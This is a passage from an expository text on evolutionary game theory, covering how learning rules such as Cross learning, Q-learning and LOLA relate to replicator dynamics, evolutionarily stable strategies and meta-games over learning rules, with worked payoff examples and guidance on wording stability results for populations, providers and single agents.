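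One can also start with an equation and build a learner that follows it. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) built one for the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation, under which an action with an above-average payoff gains probability even if the agent currently never uses it. This equation leads to equilibrium in zero-sum games, where the replicator equation produces cycles. The learner has to average payoffs over many recent rounds because the equation treats gains and losses differently, so noise in single payoffs would bias the learner.

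### Finite steps and populations of ideas

As Garrido-Merchán notes, Borgers and Sarin's limit holds only over a fixed length of time. Over unlimited time, a Cross learner with a finite step size can behave quite differently from the replicator equation. Once an action's probability is practically zero, the agent stops trying it and cannot find out that it would be better, even if it would.

In the earlier example with an opponent who plays Hawk 20% of the time, Hawk is the better action, so the replicator equation leads to Hawk from any mixture. But with α = 0.1 and an even starting mixture, the learner settles on Dove in about 18% of runs. With α = 0.01, this happens in fewer than one run in a million.

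At a mixed equilibrium, the actions earn the same average payoff, so a learner's probabilities have no tendency to rise or fall. Chance still eventually makes each Cross learner settle on one action. In the large hawk–dove population described above, about one third of the learners would end up always playing Hawk and two thirds always playing Dove.

Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2017), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, model this kind of noise as evolution in a finite population. Each player's mind contains N "ideas", and each idea stands for one action. To act, the player draws an idea at random. To learn, it goes through four steps:

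1. Draw two ideas from its own mind and one from the opponent's.
2. Work out what each of its own two ideas would earn against the opponent's idea.
3. Replace the second idea with a copy of the first, with a probability that rises with the first idea's advantage.
4. Otherwise leave the mind unchanged.

One replacement changes a probability by 1/N, so 1/N acts as the step size. As N grows, the process approaches Sato and Crutchfield's equations. The model represents memory loss by giving rarer ideas a bonus. This bonus can't bring back an idea that has disappeared completely, unlike mutation, which can always reintroduce a lost type.

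The average time until each player has only one idea left depends on the game. If one action is always better, this time grows with the logarithm of N. In matching pennies with perfect memory, it grows in proportion to N, because the probabilities circle the equilibrium and drift outwards by chance. With memory loss, play tends to return to the equilibrium, and the time grows roughly exponentially with N. A mixture can therefore last for a very long time even if the learners are certain to abandon it eventually.

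Noise can also decide between two stable states. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied Q-learners in a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 1. Their learners average a batch of B experiences before each update, so the noise falls in proportion to 1/√B. When all the agents started by defecting, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner. For rare exploration and large batches, the rates of switching between the two states are roughly

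- from defection to cooperation: exp(−B/(16α))
- from cooperation to defection: exp(−4B/α).

Learners therefore leave defection much more readily than they leave cooperation, although both states are stable in the equation without noise.

### Learning which rule to use

An agent can also use Cross's rule to choose between learning rules. Its options are then the rows of the payoff matrix between types. At each step, it chooses a type i, plays a whole match with that type's learning rule, and receives a payoff whose average against type j is a_ij. It then updates its probability of choosing each type. The derivation above still applies, with f_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j, where y_j is the probability that the opponent uses type j.

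Three conditions from earlier sections still apply. Each match must start afresh, the recorded payoff must correspond to the chosen horizon, and the agent must change its choice of rule slowly compared with the learning inside a match. If only two agents adapt their choice of rule to each other, they follow the coupled equations, and a mixed ESS of the matrix need not attract them.

This kind of learning is slow because each trial takes an entire match. If one type earns 0.05 more than another on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a Cross learner with α = 0.01 needs about 8,800 matches to raise its probability of choosing the better type from 10% to 90%.

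Geng and colleagues studied this kind of higher-level learning with fixed strategies as the options. Each agent chooses among 100 reactive strategies for a repeated donation game in which the donor loses 1 and the partner gains 5. As in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, each strategy consists of two probabilities, p and q. These agents keep all 100 strategies and adjust how often they use each one, rather than adjusting p and q directly.

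The payoffs come from a formula. With r = p − q, a player using strategy m cooperates with a user of strategy n in a share

(q_m + r_m q_n) / (1 − r_m r_n)

of the rounds. Strategy m's payoff is 5 times its partner's share minus its own. The agents learn by an actor–critic method, which raises the probability of options that do better than the agent's current average. In the limit of small steps, their probabilities follow the replicator equation with this payoff matrix.

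All 100 strategies started with equal probability. Always-defect became the most common at first, then tit for tat, then generous tit for tat. After that, the agents cycled endlessly among generous tit for tat, always-cooperate and "anti-tit-for-tat", which does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% during the cycle.

The column tests help explain this sequence. Against always-defect, which here still cooperates 1% of the time, tit for tat earns 0.030, while always-defect earns 0.040 against itself. Tit for tat therefore cannot invade while it is very rare. But in a population of these two strategies, it takes over once its share exceeds 0.5%, and it started at 1%. Generous tit for tat then invades because it earns 3.69 against tit for tat, which earns only 2 against itself.

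The payoffs among the last three strategies explain the cycle.

| Payoff to the row strategy | Generous tit for tat | Always cooperate | Anti-tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous tit for tat** | 3.84 | 3.97 | 1.61 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3.92 | 3.96 | −0.89 |
| **Anti-tit-for-tat** | 2.40 | 4.93 | 2.00 |

Always-cooperate invades generous tit for tat because it never punishes accidental defections. Once always-cooperate makes up more than about 61% of a mixture of the two, anti-tit-for-tat can exploit it and spread. Always-cooperate then declines, generous tit for tat becomes more common, and anti-tit-for-tat loses its advantage. Anti-tit-for-tat would be an ESS in this small table, but always-defect, one of the 100 options, earns 4.89 against it.

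### Harley's claim about stable learning rules

Harley argued in 1981 that a stable learning rule must learn the ESS of the stage game. The argument is easiest to follow in a large hawk–dove population with random partners. Suppose everyone uses the same rule, and it leads them to play Hawk 25% of the time. Hawk then earns 1 and Dove 0.75, so the learners average about 0.81. A mutant that always plays Hawk earns 1 and invades. The learners must play Hawk a third of the time, which is the ESS, for no fixed strategy to earn more than they do.

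Harley also proposed a rule with roughly this effect, called the relative payoff sum. The learner keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action, giving recent payoffs more weight, and adds a small constant to each total so that every action stays in use. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total.

The main objection is that Harley ignored the opponents' learning. Ignoring it is reasonable when partners change constantly, but not when the same individuals keep meeting. McNamara and colleagues' biased learner succeeded because its opponents adjusted to it. FMTL succeeds in the donation game by bringing about cooperation, even though defection is the game's only ESS.

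Even in a large population with random partners, reaching the ESS doesn't make a learning rule evolutionarily stable. If 10% of a hawk–dove population always play Hawk, the learners can reduce their own rate of playing Hawk to 26%, which keeps the overall rate at one third. Everyone then earns 2/3, so selection doesn't remove the fixed Hawks. If learning lowers payoffs at all, for example through time spent trying out actions, fixed Hawks and fixed Doves together can replace the learners completely while the population stays at the ESS. Learning persists only if the environment changes often enough for the benefits of adapting to outweigh this loss.

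Continued exploration causes a similar problem in games with a pure ESS. The Q-learners with τ = 0.5 cooperate in 10% of their prisoner's dilemmas and earn 1.29 on average, while a rare agent that always defects earns 1.40 against them. Always-defect can therefore invade, even though the Q-learners play close to the ESS of the stage game.

Harley's conclusion also needs the stage game to have an ESS. Rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 2/3 for a tie has no ESS for a rule to learn. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson take a less restrictive approach. They treat each player as a learning rule, let evolution act on the rules, and ask which equilibrium the resulting process selects.

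## What a stable state means when nothing reproduces

The stability tests use only the numbers in the payoff matrix. They give the same result for birds, for trading firms and for a single program that revises its own learning rule, but the result means something different in each case. Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, argues for keeping the mathematics apart from its interpretation, and calls y an equilibrium if

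g(y, y) ≥ g(x, y) for every alternative x,

where g(x, y) is the payoff from x when y describes what the population does. This inequality can describe several situations:

- Everyone uses strategy y, and no individual can gain by changing.
- Agents use different strategies, in the proportions y, and almost all of them are using a best reply.
- A few players each have their own strategy, listed in y, and none can gain by changing alone.

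Every ESS satisfies the inequality, but a population stays at an ESS only if types with higher payoffs become more common. Whether they do depends on how agents change type.

### How a type can spread

In biology, agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents. Couto and colleagues give this as one reason to let payoff sensitivity evolve, to the extent that it is heritable. The evidence that people inherit ways of learning is indirect. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* cites a small but robust genetic association with educational attainment, which is far from showing that people inherit a learning rule for games. Copies of a program are identical to the original, but a program that earns more isn't automatically copied more, because someone has to make the copies.

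Imitation leads to the replicator equation without births or deaths. Suppose that each agent occasionally looks at another one, chosen at random. If the other agent earns more, the observer adopts its type with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Agents of types i and j observe each other at a rate proportional to x_i x_j, so the net flow from j to i is x_i x_j (f_i − f_j). Adding up these flows gives

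dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_i x_j (f_i − f_j) = x_i (f_i − f̄).

*Diversity in Schumpeterian Games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) applies this reasoning to firms that either develop a new product or keep to proven technology. The evolutionarily stable state is a share of firms that innovate, which is larger when the new product adds more diversity to the market.

Imitators must be able to see what others earn and copy their type. They can easily copy an action, but a learning rule is usually hidden. An agent that copies another's current behaviour acquires what the other learned from its own partner, but not the learning rule that produced it. Imitation therefore fits a meta-game only if agents can copy one another's code or settings.

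Falniowski and Pliś also consider agents that compare their payoff with what every alternative would earn, including alternatives nobody uses. Absent types can then enter without a mutation. This comparison takes a lot of work when the types are learning rules, because an agent has to run or simulate an unused rule for a whole match to find out what it earns. If a game with two types has a stable mixture, every population that contains both types converges to it, whether agents imitate each other or compare payoffs directly.

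*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) calls such rules for changing type "revision protocols". Its models assume a large number of small, anonymous agents, whose payoffs depend on how many others use each strategy and not on who they are. The agents reconsider only occasionally and consider only current payoffs. A market with three large providers of trading programs doesn't fit this description, even if it contains a million programs.

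Designers and users can also select among agents by replacing those that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues interpret the changing shares of their language models in this way. The matrix describes this process only if designers and users judge agents by the payoffs it contains. Running costs alone can change the outcome. In the snowdrift game between noisy and sensitive learners, the sensitive type invades by a margin of only 0.0106. If it cost 0.02 more per round to run, users would have no reason to adopt it, and the noisy type would take over. Users must also keep each agent long enough for learning to raise its payoff, since fast-changing rules favoured selfish learning in McAvoy and colleagues' model.

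### Developmentally and culturally stable strategies

Biologists extended the ESS beyond genetic inheritance early on. Maynard Smith (1982) credits the biologist Richard Dawkins with two such extensions in *Learning the ESS*, a chapter of *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. A culturally stable strategy passes from one generation to the next by teaching or imitation, as when the young copy their elders. In a developmentally stable strategy, individual learning replaces genetic inheritance.

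Maynard Smith borrows Dawkins's example of a developmentally stable strategy, which comes from an experiment by Baldwin and Meese. They put two pigs in a box with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. In the pairs that developed a stable pattern, the dominant pig pressed the lever and ran to the food, while the subordinate pig waited at the dispenser. The pattern lasts as long as each press delivers enough food that some is left when the dominant pig arrives.

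Suppose a press delivers 10 portions, the subordinate pig eats 6 before the dominant one gets there, and pressing and running uses energy worth 1 portion. The dominant pig then gains 3 and the subordinate 6. If the dominant pig stopped pressing, it would gain nothing. If the subordinate pressed, the dominant pig would be waiting at the dispenser and could eat everything.

Each pig's own rewards maintain this pattern, without mutants or copying. The dominant pig gets half as much as its partner but has no reason to change. If it copied its more successful partner, both would wait at the dispenser and go hungry. Cultural learning would preserve the pattern only if dominant pigs copied other dominant pigs. A developmentally stable strategy may therefore not be culturally stable, even with the same payoffs.

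The pigs learn actions, but the options in a meta-game are learning rules. A learning rule can be developmentally stable in the same sense only if the agent can judge rules by their results, as the Cross learner described earlier does when it chooses a rule for each match.

### Testing the ESS conditions on a single agent

A lone optimiser is an agent that tries changes to its own learning rule and keeps those that score better. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) contrasts this kind of change, which comes from the agents' own learning, with genetic evolution, which works through replication and death. Only some of the ESS conditions apply to a lone optimiser. In the snowdrift game, for example, the noisy learner (β = 2) earns 0.618 with a noisy partner and 0.735 with a sensitive one, while the sensitive learner (β = 16) earns 0.628 and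 0.727 with the same partners.

The condition that no alternative earns more still applies when nothing reproduces, because an agent has no reason to change if no other type would earn more against its partner. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* gives three reasons for asking whether a learning rule meets this condition: if it doesn't, players may have no incentive to adopt the rule, evolution may replace it, or players who learn how to learn may abandon it. In each case the rule has to be a best reply to itself, which is why the theorem described earlier also rules out a rule that "could learn itself".

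A lone optimiser's partner may be of a different type, however, so the optimiser must compare the payoffs in its partner's column. If both learners are sensitive or both are noisy, either one gains by switching to the other type. In a pair with one of each, neither learner gains by switching, although neither type is an ESS. In general, neither learner in a pair of types i and j gains by switching if a_ij is the largest entry in column j and a_ji is the largest in column i.

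The ESS condition for ties does not apply to an agent with one fixed partner, because the agent never plays against the alternative strategy it is considering. If the alternative does as well against that partner as the current strategy, the agent has no payoff-based reason to prefer either.

Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a 90% chance of another round. A learner facing tit for tat can drift between tit for tat and always-cooperate because both earn it the same payoff. Once the learner uses always-cooperate in more than 4/9 of its matches, its partner does better by always defecting. This threshold is the same as in a population.

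Losing this condition matters most for mixed strategies, because nothing brings a lone optimiser back once it drifts away from a mixed ESS. The same is true of separate populations of buyers and sellers.

When an agent's partner is a copy of itself, testing a change against an unchanged copy means comparing entries within a column, as in the ESS test. If an update reaches both copies before they play again, the comparison is between the diagonal entries a_jj and a_ii. The two comparisons can lead to opposite choices. In the donation game with fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning is the only ESS, yet two FMTL learners earn more than two selfish ones. A provider that updates all its agents together and keeps whichever version scores better would therefore switch to FMTL.

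### Small steps and other objectives

The ESS test compares a type with every alternative in the matrix, however different. Many learners only try small changes, and they can get stuck at a point they could escape with a larger change. For example, suppose a learner's partner in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma uses grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. The learner cooperates with a fixed probability p in every round.

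| Learner's probability of cooperating | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

A learner that starts at p = 0 and tries steps of at most 0.1, the limit McAvoy and colleagues used, rejects every change and keeps earning 1.40. To improve, it would have to jump to a probability above about 0.82. A matrix that included always-defect and always-cooperate would show that always-cooperate earns more than twice as much against this partner, but not that the learner can't reach always-cooperate in such small steps.

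In the donation game, cooperating with a partner who always defects lowers the learner's payoff whatever the size of the step, so small steps don't explain why both players in a selfish pair defect.

A matrix can also omit small changes that would succeed. The matrix with β = 2 and β = 16 contains no sensitivities between those values, although a learner with β = 5.58 earns more against either of these learners than both of them do.

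Learners can also stop changing because their steps have become too small. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents playing rock–paper–scissors with random partners. Each agent followed the gradient of its own payoff and chose actions through a softmax over its preferences, which makes the probability of a rarely chosen action recover very slowly. The agents split into three equal groups, one almost always playing Rock, one Paper and one Scissors. After that, most agents changed very little, even when another action would have earned more, while a few kept switching to whichever action beat the largest group.

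The score an agent tries to raise may differ from the payoff in the matrix. Bouteiller and colleagues use "fitness" for how well an agent achieves its own objective. Han and colleagues point out, for language models, that game theory predicts rescaling the penalties will leave behaviour unchanged only if the agent's objective depends on nothing else.

For a lone optimiser, the analyst therefore needs a matrix of the agent's own objective. Suppose a learner's objective in the snowdrift game is to maximise the two players' total payoff.

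| Total payoff of the pair | with a noisy partner | with a sensitive partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner is noisy** | 1.235 | 1.363 |
| **Learner is sensitive** | 1.363 | 1.453 |

This learner prefers to be sensitive whatever its partner is, so two such learners both end up sensitive. If outsiders replace agents according to their individual payoffs, the original matrix still applies, and noisy learners can invade.

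An agent that can change its objective has to judge the new objective by the old one. In the donation game at long horizons, a selfish learner with a selfish partner earns little more than 0 on average, and it would earn almost 1 if it switched to FMTL. Switching is therefore better by the selfish objective, provided that the agent tries FMTL for a whole match. FMTL's own two objectives are total payoff and fairness. Switching back would lower total payoff, but it might not affect fairness, because two players who both defect also have equal payoffs. Whether the agent stays with FMTL can thus depend on which objective it uses to decide.

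### What a 55% mixture can mean

In the snowdrift game, the mixed ESS contains 55% sensitive and 45% noisy learners. In a large population with random matching, these percentages are shares of agents, and each agent keeps one type. If the share of sensitive learners rises to 70%, they earn about 0.003 less than noisy ones, and their share falls again.

If a single agent randomises, it uses the sensitive rule in its next match with probability 55%. A partner then earns 0.683 with either rule. But if two such agents adjust to each other, their probabilities diverge, like those of the two Cross learners in hawk–dove, until the two use different rules. The mixture can last if the agent trains against itself with a single set of probabilities.

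Bouteiller and colleagues simulated hawk–dove games in which agents learned actions rather than choosing learning rules, and the form of the mixture depended on whom each agent met. A gradient learner that trained against itself learned to randomise in the equilibrium proportions. When 200,000 learners met random partners, most ended up playing one action almost all the time, and only the population's average matched the equilibrium. The researchers point out that in fixed pairs even the average would differ, because half the population would be Hawks whatever the equilibrium proportions were.

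The learning rule also affects the form the mixture takes. In rock–paper–scissors, the gradient learners split into three groups of specialists, but when all 200,000 agents used LOLA, every agent learned to randomise equally among the three actions. Equilibrium proportions in a population's average behaviour therefore don't show whether individual agents randomise.

For a provider that deploys many agents, 55% could be the proportion of its agents that use the sensitive rule. But a provider that owned every agent and wanted the highest average payoff would not choose this mix. With a share s of sensitive learners, the average is approximately

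0.618 + 0.127s − 0.018s²,

which rises all the way to 0.727 at s = 1. The provider would deploy only sensitive learners, even though a single noisy one would earn more than the rest.

With several providers, the result depends on their number. Suppose that k providers of equal size have deployed only sensitive learners, which meet at random across the whole market. If a provider replaces one of its agents with a noisy learner, that agent's payoff rises by 0.0085. The other agents now sometimes meet a noisy opponent, against which they earn 0.628 instead of 0.727, and together they lose about 0.099. The provider owns a fraction 1/k of them, so it gains from the replacement only if 0.0085 is greater than 0.099/k, which requires at least 12 providers. With 100 providers, about 61% of agents are sensitive in equilibrium, and the share approaches 55% as the number of providers grows. The ESS is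 therefore a good guide to a market in which thousands of users each choose one agent, but not to one with three providers.

The percentages can also express uncertainty. Milchtaich notes that an infinite population may represent all the characteristics players could have, even if the actual number of players is finite. In that case, 55% is the probability that the next partner will be sensitive.

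### Prediction or incentive check

Some researchers use stable states to predict where a population will end up. Sandholm explains that this approach is appealing because traditional equilibrium analysis assumes that players fully understand the game and correctly anticipate what others will do, which is implausible when there are many players. Agents who occasionally switch to a better strategy need much less knowledge, and in several classes of games they still reach an equilibrium. When a game has a single stable state that attracts all starting mixtures, Falniowski and Pliś regard that state as the limiting state of the whole system.

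Others use the analysis only to check incentives. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* treats it as a weak requirement that any lasting learning rule be a best reply to itself, and doesn't model how rules spread. Players have a reason to abandon a rule that fails this requirement, but a rule that meets it may still never become common.

A comparison by Han and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for language models. They calculated how four strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would fare in a population of 100 agents that imitate one another, and increased all the penalties in steps. Larger penalties strengthen selection, so always-defect became more common. Its share was 45% at one quarter of the original penalties and almost 100% at the largest. Over the same range, the play of five language models most resembled always-defect in only 26% to 31% of cases. In the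 language models' pooled results, the share of always-defect fell as penalties grew, which did not happen in any of the eighty settings of the evolutionary model that the researchers tried.

The evolutionary model describes selection among strategies, while the language models were fixed agents that had never gone through it. Han and colleagues do not conclude that the evolutionary model is wrong. The comparison is evidence against using a stable state to predict the behaviour of agents that nobody has selected by these payoffs. It does not show what would happen if users started replacing agents according to those payoffs.

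Even when agents do adapt, a prediction depends on how they adapt. In the stag hunt simulations of Bouteiller and colleagues, a population of gradient learners and a population of LOLA learners played the same stage game, and both started with probabilities centred on one half. The gradient learners all ended up hunting hares, while the LOLA learners all ended up hunting stags.

Using the matrix to check incentives is safer than using it to make predictions, because the check needs only accurate payoffs and a correct account of who meets whom. A prediction also needs evidence about how agents change type. For trading programs, this could be records showing that firms replace programs that earn less, judge them by the same payoffs as the matrix, and wait until learning has had its effect. Without such evidence, the 55% figure only summarizes the incentives to be sensitive when most others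 are noisy and to be noisy when most others are sensitive.

Findings of instability usually apply more widely than findings of stability. A newcomer that earns more than the residents can disturb them through reproduction, imitation or replacement, as long as someone introduces it and higher payoffs lead to more use. A finding of stability holds only for the types in the payoff matrix. But instability also depends on how the agents change. A type that a single newcomer could invade may persist if a provider updates all its agents together, or if an agent pursues a different objective or tries only small changes.

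### Wording the result

The following statements are defensible for the snowdrift example if no other types are available and the stated conditions hold.

| How types change | What an analyst can write |
|---|---|
| Offspring | "If sensitivity is heritable and learners with higher payoffs leave more offspring, the population will settle at about 55% sensitive learners." |
| Imitation | "If agents can copy one another's learning rules and copy those that earn more, the population will settle at about 55% sensitive learners." |
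| Many separate users | "If users choose agents by these payoffs, the market will move towards 55% sensitive learners." |
| One provider that owns all agents | "Sensitive learners alone give the highest average payoff, although a single noisy learner would earn more than the others." |
| One agent adjusting itself | "If it seeks its own payoff and can switch between the two rules, the agent gains about 0.01 per round by using the rule that its partner does not use." |
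| Unknown | "Neither rule is a best reply to itself, so an agent whose partner uses the same rule has an incentive to switch." |

"Invades" and "takes over" describe changes in the share of a population that uses a strategy. For a single agent, "would gain by switching" is more accurate, and the analyst should also state what the agent is trying to maximise and which changes it can make.
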